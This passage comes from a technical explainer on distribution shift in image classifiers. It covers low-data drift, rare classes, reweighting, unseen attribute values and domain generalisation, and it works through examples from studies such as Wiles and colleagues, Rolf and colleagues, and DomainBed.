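where a is the attribute, y is the label and x_core is the part of the image that defines the label. On the grid this ratio is 1 for all three colours, because colour and shape are independent, and Yang and colleagues themselves note that such attributes drop out of their formula. A classifier that knew the training distribution exactly would therefore be as confident about a blue heart as about a red one. The errors on blue images come from having too few of them to learn from, which the ratio doesn't measure.

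### Small training sets and rare classes

In low-data drift, some attribute values have few training images, but the training set as a whole need not be small. The low-data set with N = 90, for example, has 6,090 images. Discarding nine tenths of an evenly mixed training set would leave far fewer images but cause no shift, because every colour would still be as common in training as at test.

When Wiles and colleagues shrank the whole training set, they kept the scarce images at 0.1% of the total, so a set of 10,000 images has ten scarce ones and a set of 1,000 has one. The classifier gets fewer examples of both the common and the scarce values, and a fall in accuracy could come from having fewer of either.

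A rare class causes a different problem, because a classifier also learns how often each class occurs. Suppose that hearts, in all colours, make up 2% of the training images, while squares and ellipses make up 49% each. If a blurred figure looks equally like a heart and an ellipse, a classifier that had learned the training frequencies exactly would give "ellipse" a probability of 49/51, or 96%. That probability is correct for the training mix, but on a test set with equal numbers of each shape, "ellipse" would be wrong for half of these blurred figures.

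An engineer who knows the test frequencies can correct this without collecting more images. Multiplying each shape's probability by its test frequency, dividing by its training frequency and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 50% for each of the two shapes. The same correction doesn't work for rare blue images, because the shapes were already equally frequent in training. A rare class also has few images to learn from, so the two problems often occur together.

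Papers differ on whether low-data drift includes class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list class imbalance as a separate shift, whereas Jeon and colleagues describe the unequal numbers of pictures per animal in iWildCam as low-data drift, although the animal is the label there. Wiles and colleagues use the same dataset but make camera locations scarce. Results for "low-data drift on iWildCam" could therefore concern animals with few images in one paper and camera locations with few images in another.

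The same N can also mean different degrees of scarcity on different datasets. On dSprites only blue is scarce, so ten extra images all show blue shapes. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in a room, Wiles and colleagues make eight of ten colours scarce. With four shapes, there are 32 scarce colour-shape combinations, and N = 10 leaves at least 22 of them empty. On iWildCam, 79 locations are scarce, so at N = 10 at least 69 have no training images, and much of the test measures performance on unseen values.

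### When the few blue images are mostly squares

With N = 6, the blue training images might be five squares, one heart and no ellipses. Blue would then predict "square" in training but not at test, a spurious correlation arising by chance. The following probabilities assume that each draw is equally likely to give any of the three shapes.

| Blue images (N) | One shape makes up at least two thirds | At least one shape is missing |
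|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| 9 | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 0.002% |

Accidents like this are common with a handful of images and practically disappear by N = 30.

In ordinary training, the accidental cue is weak because it applies to so few images. With five blue squares and one blue heart among 6,006 training images, learning how often each shape occurs in blue would lower the average loss by only about 0.0006. Oversampling blue images to balance the colours can turn this accident of sampling into a useful shortcut. The training procedure would draw each blue image 500 times as often as each red or green one, so blue images would make up a third of the draws. Learning the same cue would then lower the average loss by about 0.22, a fifth of its starting value.

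It works better to balance every combination of shape and colour, which is the correction Wiles and colleagues describe. The single blue heart would then count as much as the five blue squares together. But the training set has no blue ellipses, so blue would still rule out "ellipse".

Overall accuracy can't distinguish this shortcut from random guessing. Suppose two classifiers name every red and green shape correctly, but one answers "square" for every blue shape and the other guesses at random on blue shapes. Both score 77.8% on the even test set. Accuracy by cell shows the difference, because the first classifier gets all of the blue squares right and none of the other blue shapes, while the second gets about a third of each blue shape right.

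Repeating the draw also helps distinguish an accidental correlation from a planted one, because the favoured shape will vary between draws, whereas a planted correlation would stay the same. But averaging the scores over several draws, as Wiles and colleagues do, doesn't cancel the loss of accuracy, because an accidental preference for hearts lowers accuracy just as much as one for squares.

Jeon and colleagues include some of this unevenness in their definition. In their example, red images are rare and the shapes among them are unevenly distributed. This may be more realistic, since a few images of a rare condition are seldom balanced. But their shift therefore changes p(shape | colour) for the rare colour as well as p(colour), so a low score could reflect an association between shape and colour as well as scarcity.

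The same thing happens to every class at once in *few-shot classification*, where a model already trained on other classes must learn new ones from a few images each. If the only training picture of a bird shows it on a branch, the branch fits the label as well as the bird does. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) measures how much such coincidences can lower accuracy.

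The FewSTAB benchmark uses an image-captioning model to list the objects and properties in each picture. It then selects five classes with one or five training images each. All the training images of a class share an attribute that is absent from those of the other four. The test images of a class lack that attribute and, where possible, contain one that was paired with another class in training. For example, if the training images of lions all show water, a test image might show a lion without water, in a colour that was paired with a different animal.

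One of the ten methods tested was ProtoNet, which compares a new image with an average of the training images from each class. With five training images per class from miniImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, ProtoNet averaged 52.0% accuracy on the worst class in each randomly drawn task and 32.1% on the worst class in each FewSTAB task. With one image per class, it averaged 22.0% and 14.0%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the larger drop at five images to the stronger evidence for the correlation in the training images. But ProtoNet lost 38% of its original accuracy with five images and 36% with one, so the low original accuracy in the one-image tasks may explain most of the difference between the two drops.

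Adding a misleading attribute to the test images lowered accuracy more than removing the familiar one. In five-image tasks from miniImageNet, choosing test images without their own class's attribute lowered worst-class accuracy by an average of 5.1 points across the ten methods. Requiring an attribute from another class as well increased the drop to 13.3 points. These numbers don't measure how often harmful coincidences arise, because the benchmark picks both the training and the test images to produce them.

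### How error falls as a group grows

With more blue images, accidents become unlikely and the classifier sees more of the variation among blue shapes. Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, fitted a formula to this improvement. For a group g, such as all the blue images, it is

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training images from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The other letters are constants that one estimates by training many models on different mixtures.

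Only the group's own images can reduce the error term with n_g. Adding an image from any group reduces the term with n, which makes sense if training on red squares helps the network learn about blue squares. The constant δ_g is the error that remains however large the training set gets.

CIFAR-4, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gives a worked example. For the animals, the fitted values are σ = 1.9, p = 0.47 and δ = 0.0011. Leaving out the term for total data, the predicted error with 500 animal images is

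1.9² × 500^(−0.47) + 0.0011 = 0.196,

or 19.6%. With 5,000 animal images it is 6.7%. Ten times as many images cut the error to about a third, and halving it takes about 4.4 times as many.

The curve is much steeper for small groups. Adding one image to a group of 500 lowers the predicted error by about 0.018 percentage points, compared with about 0.0006 for a group of 5,000. If two groups follow similar curves, an engineer with a fixed budget should collect images from the smaller group first. But the curve's constants can differ between groups, and a group that is harder to classify or benefits less from the other groups' data may need more than an equal share of the images.

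The formula is unreliable for very small groups, including those at the smallest values of N in a low-data benchmark. With 15 animal images, it predicts an impossible error of 101%. Rolf and colleagues warn that their fits are unstable. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, had the same difficulty fitting power-law curves to their own data and used straight lines instead.

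### What reweighting can repair

Collecting more images may be expensive or impossible, so engineers often try to make better use of the ones they have. *Importance weighting* multiplies each image's loss by p_test/p_train, the ratio of its frequency at test to its frequency in training. In the low-data set with N = 90, this gives a blue image a weight of about 22.6 and a red or green one a weight of about 0.68. Oversampling has nearly the same effect, because each blue image is used in training about 33 times as often as each red or green one.

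Weighting can help when the network can reduce mistakes on some images only by making more on others. A small network, or one with a strong penalty on large weights, may not be able to fit every image. Ordinary training would then allow many mistakes on blue images in return for a slight improvement on red and green ones. Weighting increases the loss from mistakes on blue images enough to change that balance.

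Reweighting can't add missing variety. If none of the 90 images shows a small blue heart upside down, repeating them 33 times won't add one. The weights also have much less effect once the network has memorised the blue images, because 33 times a loss near zero is still near zero. Ordinary training reached that point on Waterbirds.

Weighting also makes the average vary more from one sample of blue images to another, because a third of it now depends on 90 images. A common measure of effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each image. By this measure, the 6,090 weighted images in the example are equivalent to about 764 equally weighted ones.

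Rolf and colleagues found that importance weighting and group DRO helped most when one group made up a very small share of the training data, but even then a better allocation of training images helped more. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* argues that, for a finite training set, weighting the data only partway from the training mix to the target mix works better than full importance weighting.

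The standard model of Wiles and colleagues oversamples scarce images, so its errors on blue shapes in their low-data experiments remain despite oversampling. Where oversampling helps, the measured error is probably lower than it would be with ordinary training.

### Under-represented people

Wiles and colleagues motivate low-data drift with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

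These figures describe the services only as they were at the time. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the finished services from outside and couldn't vary the training data, so their audit established a large difference in accuracy but didn't show how much of it came from a shortage of training images.

Alloula and colleagues did vary the training data, and found that extra images from a group sometimes made no difference. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on sets of a fixed size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Their image tasks were telling even digits from odd ones, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and classifying skin lesions.

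On the chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether the retraining set contained only older patients or none. Patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, yet giving them a larger share didn't reduce the model's loss on them. By contrast, on the skin-lesion images, which came from several sources, the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source when the retraining set had no images from it. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it consistently predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

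Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups. For two groups with the same label, they compare the distributions of the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. They use *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

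If this distance is at most ε for each label, and only the last layer changes, they prove that

|change in group accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

For example, with ε = 0.05 and a change of one percentage point in overall accuracy, no choice of group shares can change either group's accuracy by more than 11 points. This is because a last layer can't treat two groups very differently if it receives nearly the same numbers for both. When ε is large, the effect can be large but doesn't have to be.

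Half of the digits were red and half green, and the model's accuracy on either colour hardly depended on that colour's share of the retraining set. But its accuracy on digits below five, or on those above five, fell sharply when that group's share became small. The distance between the low and high digits was 0.17, about twice that between the colours. This is plausible because a network must recognise different shapes to tell that 2 and 8 are both even, but it can ignore their colour. Blue hearts would similarly need few training images if the network represented them much like red hearts.

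The evidence is weaker for the smallest groups. In the main experiments, the model had already been trained on every group before the retraining, so a group with a 0% share wasn't entirely new to it. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch or retrained all the layers, group shares had larger effects, with slopes up to ten times as steep. The correlation between distance and sensitivity remained, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. An experiment that deliberately reduced the distance by about 13% also reduced the sensitivity, but the accuracy slope only fell from 0.01 to 0.00, which is too small a change to be strong evidence.

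As a practical test, Alloula and colleagues adapted two large models, each pretrained on more than a million images, to chest X-rays. Balancing the retraining data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type of procedure or the direction from which the X-ray was taken improved average accuracy across the groups by two to three percentage points. For these models, a hospital with money for more images would do better to fill gaps in the kinds of X-ray than to balance the numbers of men and women.

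That advice may not extend to more narrowly defined groups of patients. Alloula and colleagues divided the data into two groups at a time and caution that we can learn little about ethnicity in general from comparing white with non-white patients. The largest errors in *Gender Shades* were for darker-skinned women, and dividing the data by gender alone would have averaged them with the much lower errors for lighter-skinned women.

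## Unseen data shift: attribute values missing from training

In unseen data shift, N is zero, and the classifier has to name blue shapes after training only on red and green ones. An animal classifier that trained on daytime photographs faces the same problem at night. Wiles and colleagues define the shift by three conditions on an attribute yᵃ and one of its values v:

- p_train(yᵃ = v) = 0
- p_test(yᵃ = v) > 0
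- p_train(yᵃ = u) > 0 for more than one value u

In the grid of coloured shapes, v is blue, and two values, red and green, remain in training. The third condition is easy to overlook, and some benchmarks don't meet it.

### Why one familiar value is not enough

If every training figure is pure red on a black background, a network could learn shapes from the red values alone. A green heart would then look like an empty picture, because its red values are zero everywhere. Adding green figures makes this rule fail in training, so the network has to recognise shapes in a way that works for both colours. This is the reason for the third condition. Wiles and colleagues point out that the usual definition of generalising to new distributions doesn't include it.

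Training on two colours still doesn't guarantee success with a third. The rule "name the shape if the figure is red or green, and otherwise answer 'square'" fits every training image. A network is unlikely to learn exactly that rule, but it can easily fail to learn how to process blue. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the blue values by adjustable weights, and a training step changes those weights in proportion to the blue values in the images. If the figures are pure red or pure green and the network receives the raw values, the blue values are always zero, so the data never change these weights from their random starting values. The first layer then has only these random weights to process a blue heart.

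Small details of a dataset can expose a network to colours that seem to be missing from training. In the version of dSprites that Jeon and colleagues use, the figures are red, yellow or blue and the backgrounds are orange, green or purple. Their purple contains as much blue light as their blue, so the network is trained on that level of blue even if there are no blue figures. Engineers can also alter the colours of training images at random, a technique called *colour jitter*. With enough jitter, training can include colours that are missing from the collected images. Wiles and colleagues found it essential on Shapes3D and on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robot arm.

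CelebA, as Jeon and colleagues use it, doesn't meet the third condition. Their label is gender, and the attributes are hair colour (black or other), smiling (yes or no) and hair style (straight or other). Since each attribute has two values, withholding one leaves only one for training. The same is true of their clothing photographs from DeepFashion, where a pattern, for example, is either floral or solid. Both datasets do meet their definition, which requires only that some attribute values absent from training appear at test.

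What the classifier can learn on CelebA depends on which value is missing from training. If all the training portraits show black hair, hair colour hardly varies, so the classifier has no chance to learn to ignore it. If they all show "other" hair, they can include blond, brown and grey, which gives the classifier plenty of variation to learn from before it is tested on black hair. The labels record a single training value in both cases, so whether a dataset meets the third condition depends partly on how finely it is labelled.

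A classifier may also generalise to new values of an attribute after seeing only one in training. An attribute that never changes can't help to predict the label, so training doesn't push the network to rely on it. Jeon and colleagues plotted the features of their best and worst methods on CelebA in two dimensions, with hair style as the unseen attribute, and judged all of them insensitive to it. This is weak evidence, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences and "other" covers many hair styles. But it suggests that the third condition gives us a reason to expect generalisation and isn't required for it.

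### New values, new classes and new combinations

The same gap in a training set can pose different problems, depending on the question that the classifier has to answer.

| Missing from training | Question at test | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| All blue images | Which shape is it? | Unseen data shift |
| All hearts | Which colour is it? | Unseen data shift |
| All hearts | Which shape is it? | New class |
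| Blue hearts only | Which shape is it? | New combination |

In unseen data shift, some attribute values are missing from training, but every label value is always present. For example, a classifier that names colours may be trained without any hearts. It has still seen every colour it needs to name, and only has to recognise those colours on a new shape. Shape could not be the label here, because a classifier can't learn the name "heart" without training examples of it, however clearly its features distinguish a heart from a square.

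If only the blue hearts are missing, every colour and every shape still occurs in training, so the first of the three conditions fails. Blue then becomes misleading evidence that a shape is not a heart, as with the missing blue ellipses in the low-data example. If all the blue images are missing, the training set gives no evidence about blue shapes. The many-to-many tests in Spawrious, the benchmark of generated dog pictures, rely on missing combinations like the blue hearts.

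New combinations are hard to avoid because their number grows exponentially with the number of properties. Ten properties with three values each give 59,049. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, argue that a model that relies on statistical patterns needs training images from most combinations. A model that had learned how each property separately affects the image would need far fewer, since it could combine familiar values in new ways.

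### Values between the familiar ones and values beyond them

Some attributes, such as viewing angle, have a natural order. If a classifier has trained on objects photographed from 20° and 60°, handling a view from 40° is *interpolation*, and handling a view from 120°, outside the training range, is *extrapolation*. Hospitals and painting styles have no such order, so the distinction doesn't apply to them.

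Schott and colleagues tested both, along with new combinations. They used dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and CelebGlow, a set of computer-generated faces with graded changes in age, smile, hair colour and other features. Each model had to estimate the properties of an image, such as the size and position of a figure. The experimenters put about 30% of each dataset in the training set and the rest in the test set, and divided the images in four ways:

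- For *composition*, they removed one corner of the range of combinations, so that training might include small hearts and large squares but no large hearts.
- For *interpolation*, they removed values at regular intervals within the range of each property.
- For *extrapolation*, they removed all values above a threshold.
- For comparison, they also divided the images at random.

They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches. These included networks trained directly on the property values, networks pretrained on ImageNet, and methods that first learn features with little or no labelling. For each property they computed

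R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the property in the full dataset),

which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 when the errors are as large as those from always guessing the overall mean.

For example, a figure might have six equally common sizes, numbered 1 to 6, with only sizes 1 to 4 in the training set. A model that answers "4" for every larger figure has a mean squared error of 2.5 on sizes 5 and 6. The variance of all six sizes is about 2.9, so R² is only 0.14. A model with a low R² may therefore have recognised a large figure and given the largest size in its training set, rather than answering at random.

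The models behaved rather like this. Schott and colleagues divided each estimate's distance from the training mean by the true value's distance from that mean. In the example, the training mean is 2.5, so answering "4" for a figure of size 6 gives a ratio of 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. For properties outside the training range, most ratios were between 0 and 1, so most estimates were too close to the training mean. Different models also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, their estimates had correlations of at least 0.57 with one another but −0.48 or lower with the true values.

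The drop in performance depended heavily on the dataset. On Shapes3D, the models performed fairly well on new combinations and intermediate values but much less well on values outside the training range. CelebGlow showed a similar pattern. On MPI3D, the most realistic of the four datasets, performance dropped sharply in all three tests. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object always appear in roughly the same places, so a network can read their colours from fixed spots. On MPI3D, it has to find the robot's finger before it can identify the colour of the object on its tip.

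These results don't translate directly into accuracy under unseen data shift. In the main tests of Schott and colleagues, a model has to estimate the unfamiliar property, whereas a classifier of coloured shapes only has to ignore the unfamiliar colour. A second experiment, in which only one property had a value not seen in training, is closer to unseen data shift. The models estimated that property poorly, but their estimates of the others, such as position when the size was new, usually stayed close to those from the random split. These estimates did vary much more between models than in the random split.

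The experiments also offer some evidence that the failure comes from the features the models learn, not from their final stage. When Schott and colleagues gave the final stage of a model ideal features, with a separate number for each property, it generalised almost perfectly to new values and combinations, with R² of at least 0.99. Pretraining on ImageNet seemed to help on MPI3D, but no model succeeded in all the tests.

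Collecting more of the same images may help less than collecting different ones. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues repeated their comparison of methods with up to three times as many training images (576 instead of 192 for unseen data shift on Shapes3D), and the overall pattern stayed similar. Because they plotted each method's accuracy relative to a standard network, the result compares the methods but doesn't show how much the extra images helped.

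Handwritten digits show the difference between interpolation and extrapolation in a classifier more clearly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used Rotated MNIST, in which each digit is rotated to one of six angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on five of the angles and tested on the sixth.

| Angle missing from training | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
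|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM accuracy at that angle | 95.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 96.7% |

The error is about 1% at the four middle angles, which have training angles on both sides. It is 4.4% and 3.3% at the two end angles, although the nearest training angle is still only 15° away. All six tests meet the definition of unseen data shift.

### Withholding values from a labelled dataset

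The simplest way to create this shift is to take a dataset with labelled attributes and remove every training image that has certain attribute values. Wiles and colleagues removed a much larger share of the values from some datasets than from others. The last column below gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that is always right on images with familiar values and guesses at random on the rest, assuming that all values are equally common in the test set.

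| Dataset | Possible answers | Attribute values kept | Attribute values removed | Accuracy with guessing on missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 3 shapes | 2 colours | 1 colour | 77.8% |
| MPI3D | 6 shapes | 2 colours | 4 colours | 44.4% |
| Shapes3D | 4 shapes | 2 colours | 8 colours | 40.0% |
| SmallNORB | 5 kinds of toy | 4 camera angles | 14 camera angles | 37.8% |

A model that knew the familiar values and guessed the missing ones would score above 70% on dSprites but far below 70% on SmallNORB, so overall accuracy is hard to compare between the two. Reporting accuracy separately for familiar and missing values would solve this.

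The choice of values matters as well as their number. If the 18 camera angles in SmallNORB are numbered in order, the four that Wiles and colleagues kept span only 60°, and many test pictures show a toy from behind or from a side absent from training. Jeon and colleagues used five angles, at 0°, 80°, 160°, 240° and 320°, and the size of their training set is consistent with removing one. Because the angles form a circle, the missing one has a training angle within 80° on each side. Both papers report results for unseen data shift on SmallNORB, but the network has to generalise much further in the test by Wiles and colleagues.

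### Predicting colour instead of shape

Wiles and colleagues also swapped the label and the attribute on dSprites. They left some shapes out of training and tested the classifiers on predicting the colour of figures with those shapes. Every method they tried did this almost perfectly. The original task, predicting the shape of figures in a colour missing from training, was harder and showed larger differences between the methods.

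If each of the two tasks is missing one value, training covers six of the nine cells in both, and the pictures come from the same simple dataset. A missing attribute value therefore can't explain why the original task is difficult.

A likely explanation is that a network can identify a figure's colour without recognising its outline. It could add up the red, green and blue values across the image and choose the largest total, which works for a heart even if the training images contained only squares and ellipses. To identify a shape, it has to use the arrangement of the coloured pixels, which it detects with weights fitted to particular colours, so a new colour can disrupt shape recognition.

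This fits Schott and colleagues' finding that an unfamiliar value of one property often left the estimates of the others almost intact. It also means that a score for unseen data shift applies only to the pairing of label and attribute that was tested. A near-perfect score might come from a robust network or from a pairing in which the missing attribute hardly affects the evidence for the label. When every method succeeds, including the standard one, the pairing is much more likely to be the explanation.

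The control is limited because Wiles and colleagues ran it only on dSprites, where they had added three distinct colours to the figures. In photographs, shadows and tinted light make an object's colour vary from one part to the next, and its colour may be harder to name when its shape is unfamiliar.

### Leaving out one image style

Other benchmarks withhold a whole style of picture from training. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and a classifier trains on some styles and has to name the objects in another. Researchers call each style a *domain* and the task *domain generalisation*, so *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats unseen data shift as a subset of domain shift.

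Style is a much broader attribute than colour. Going from photographs to sketches removes colour, shading and most of the background at once, so a low score doesn't show which of these changes caused the errors. How experimenters use PACS determines whether it meets the third condition of Wiles and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues describe training on photographs and testing on sketches, which gives the network a single style to learn from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, so the network could learn that style varies while the object stays the same.

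Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether domain generalisation methods are better than ordinary training. Many of these methods add a penalty to the training error to discourage the network from treating the domains differently. *CORAL*, for example, pushes the features from each domain towards the same mean and covariance. *DANN* trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the first network to make that impossible. *Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, looks for features for which the same last layer is best in every domain. These penalties need at least two training domains to compare, which is the third condition.

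Published results were hard to compare because researchers used different networks, image alterations and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built *DomainBed*, a suite of seven datasets on which they ran ERM and eight other methods under the same conditions. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 combinations of settings per method, and repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

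On four of the datasets, ERM did better on average than the best published results cited. On PACS, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5%.

| Style missing from training on PACS | ERM accuracy on that style |
|---|---|
| Art paintings | 88.1% |
| Cartoons | 78.0% |
| Photographs | 97.8% |
| Sketches | 79.1% |

The score for photographs hardly measures performance on an unseen style, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. The comparison with published results also favours ERM, since most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network.

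The comparison within DomainBed is fairer. ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, while the best of the other methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst, group DRO, averaged 65.5%. For these figures, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three.

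The seven-dataset average includes Colored MNIST, which tests spurious correlation instead. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test-domain images to help choose settings, IRM scored 70.2% on this dataset and ERM scored 58.5%. That gap accounts for all of IRM's small lead in the overall average (69.2% against 68.9%), since IRM was about 1.8 points behind ERM on the other six datasets. The conclusion that specialised methods add little is therefore well supported for new image styles and rotations, but less so for spurious correlation.

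An engineer can't use test images to choose settings when the new domain is unknown. They have to judge a network by its accuracy on familiar domains, or hold out one of those domains as a substitute for the unknown one. Holding out a domain resembles the real problem more closely, but it gave lower scores on several DomainBed datasets. Wiles and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar validation images on the hospital and camera-trap data, and neither kind was consistently better.

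Wiles and colleagues report progress over ERM and DomainBed does not, but their ERM baselines differ. Wiles and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to pretraining and to altering the training images at random, both of which DomainBed's ERM networks already had on every dataset except the two based on MNIST. The two papers largely agree on methods designed for domain generalisation. Wiles and colleagues found that these methods, particularly DANN, sometimes helped, but they were rarely much better than simple image alterations.

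*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that existing methods sacrifice too much training accuracy. The error on a new domain is at most the error on the training domains plus the gap between the two errors. A penalty that narrows the gap by two points doesn't help if it raises the training error by three. The paper therefore proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error, and presents its results as support for this explanation.

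The finding still held in 2025, at least for methods that try to make features independent of the domain. Jeon and colleagues controlled the shift in five datasets, on which a pretrained ResNet-18 with ordinary training averaged 81.5%. IRM averaged 80.3%, and two versions of a newer method, CausIRL, averaged 80.8% and 82.0%. These averages cover all the kinds of shift in the study, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen values.

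Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic pictures to recognise cartoons. They say an engineer who needed a cartoon classifier would find it easiest to collect and label a few cartoons. That would turn the problem into low-data drift.

### Corrupting the test images

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, needs no attribute labels. It applies corruptions such as noise and artificial snow to the ImageNet test pictures and measures how accurately a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet names the objects in them. The pictures are otherwise unchanged, so a drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

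One can treat the type of corruption as an attribute whose value is "none" throughout training. ImageNet-C then meets the first two conditions for unseen data shift but fails the third, because the network has only one value to learn from. Schott and colleagues distinguish their tests from such benchmarks for a related reason. Size and position already vary in their training images, so a model can learn how each affects a picture, whereas artificial snow introduces a new kind of variation. This distinction is less clear in practice, because large photograph collections contain some grainy and blurred pictures, and perhaps some real snowstorms.

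Randomly altering images during training can also expose a model to values that were meant to be unseen. Jeon and colleagues considered using corruptions as additional attributes, but were concerned that some of the methods they compared might handle these shifts directly by applying similar alterations to the training images. They left corruptions out of the main experiments and tested them separately on CelebA, using impulse noise, snow and elastic distortion. Each corruption was either present or absent, so withholding one value again left only one in training.

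They also tried finding attributes automatically. Using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, they sorted the CelebA portraits into six clusters, built training groups from four of them and tested on the other two. Each training group contained two clusters, which satisfies the third condition. But the clusters have no names. If a classifier fails on the ones missing from training, the engineer knows that those portraits differ in some way, but not whether to collect more portraits of people wearing hats, in profile or in dark rooms.

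Corruption can also destroy the evidence that a classifier needs. Heavy noise can hide a shape's outline, and then even a classifier trained on noisy pictures would make mistakes. A blue heart has as clear an outline as a red one, so a perfect classifier of coloured shapes would lose no accuracy on a colour missing from training. To find out how much of the loss in accuracy under noise comes from unfamiliarity, an experimenter would have to compare two networks on the same noisy test pictures, one trained with that noise and one without.

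## Whether these are three distinct kinds of shift

Wiles and colleagues call spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift the building blocks of more complex shifts. For one label and one attribute, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Images from the same cell look the same in training and at test, so a shift can only change how often each cell occurs.
2. The frequency of a cell is p(label | attribute) × p(attribute).
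3. Spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change p(attribute).
4. Any shift in these two variables is therefore some combination of the three.

The formula in their paper is slightly different because it adds the products over all values of the attribute, which gives p(label), the overall frequency of each label. The argument needs a separate product for each cell, because p(label) is the same in every dataset. Each shape makes up a third of the images in all three training sets of coloured shapes and in the test set. With that correction, the second premise is a rule of probability, and any doubts concern the other steps.

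### Rare hearts and the order of the factors

In the earlier example of a rare class, hearts make up 2% of the training images. Suppose that share is the same in every colour. The colours are equally common, so p(colour) is the same as at test and only p(shape | colour) changes. But shape and colour are independent here, so this isn't a spurious correlation. A rare class can therefore change p(label | attribute) too, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise.

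Wiles and colleagues have a reply available, because their framework treats the label as one property among many. Their definition of low-data drift then covers rare hearts as well as rare blue figures. This closes the gap, but low-data drift can now change either factor. It is tidier to use three factors,

p(label, attribute) = p(label) × p(attribute) × r(label, attribute),

where r compares the frequency of a cell with what it would be if label and attribute were independent. A rare class changes p(label), a rare colour changes p(attribute), and a spurious correlation changes r. In the spurious-correlation set with N = 30, r is 2.98 for red squares and 0.01 for red hearts.

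The match between shifts and factors also depends on the order of factorisation. The frequency of a cell can equally be written as p(attribute | label) × p(label). In this form, low-data drift and spurious correlation both change p(colour | shape), and neither changes p(shape). Barsbey and colleagues use this order to divide shifts. They call a change in p(label) *subpopulation shift* and a change in p(image | label) *mechanism shift*, and they place spurious correlation under mechanism shift. A shortage of blue images belongs there too, because a smaller share of the squares is blue in training than at test. This change in the mix of colours for a given shape also meets their definition of a spurious correlation.

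It still makes sense to put the attribute first, because a classifier works from the image to the label. In the spurious-correlation set with N = 30, red squares are about 300 times as common as red hearts. If a blurred red figure looked equally like either shape, a classifier that knew the training distribution exactly would give "square" a probability of 99.7%, but the correct probability on the test set is 50%. In the low-data set with N = 90, blue squares and blue hearts are equally common in training and at test, so the correct probability for a similarly blurred blue figure is 50% both times. Unlimited training data would therefore fix the shortage of blue images but not the spurious correlation.

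On clear figures, the best possible classifier names the shape correctly under all three shifts. The difference there comes from how a network learns.

The argument from blurred figures also assumes that the attribute is visible. For example, a dark patch might usually mean a tumour in slides from one hospital and a thick slice of tissue in slides from another. If nothing in the slide shows which hospital it came from, the best answer depends on the share of slides from each hospital, so a change in p(hospital) alone can make the trained classifier wrong.

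### From no blue images to one

Wiles and colleagues say that unseen data shift is a special case of low-data drift, which they list separately because of its practical importance. So they don't claim that the three kinds of shift are independent. The question is whether adding one blue image to a training set that had none changes the problem or only makes it slightly easier.

The mathematics of reweighting does change at N = 0, where the importance weight of a blue image, (6,000 + N) / 3N, is undefined. The weight is 22.6 at N = 90 and about 2,000 at N = 1. But the correction is already hardly usable at N = 1, because a third of the weighted average would rest on one image and the effective sample size would fall to about 9, compared with 764 at N = 90.

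One blue image can even be worse than none, because oversampling can turn its shape into a false rule about blue.

Whether a missing value matters also depends on how wide the gap is. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) studies tables of numbers instead of images, and creates shifts by removing a connected region from the training data. In its illustration, the value to predict rises and falls in waves across two input variables. The paper treats small scattered holes in the training data as an ordinary test, and one connected hole about as wide as the waves as a shift. By the same reasoning, a missing shade of blue is a small gap if the training set contains the shades on either side of it.

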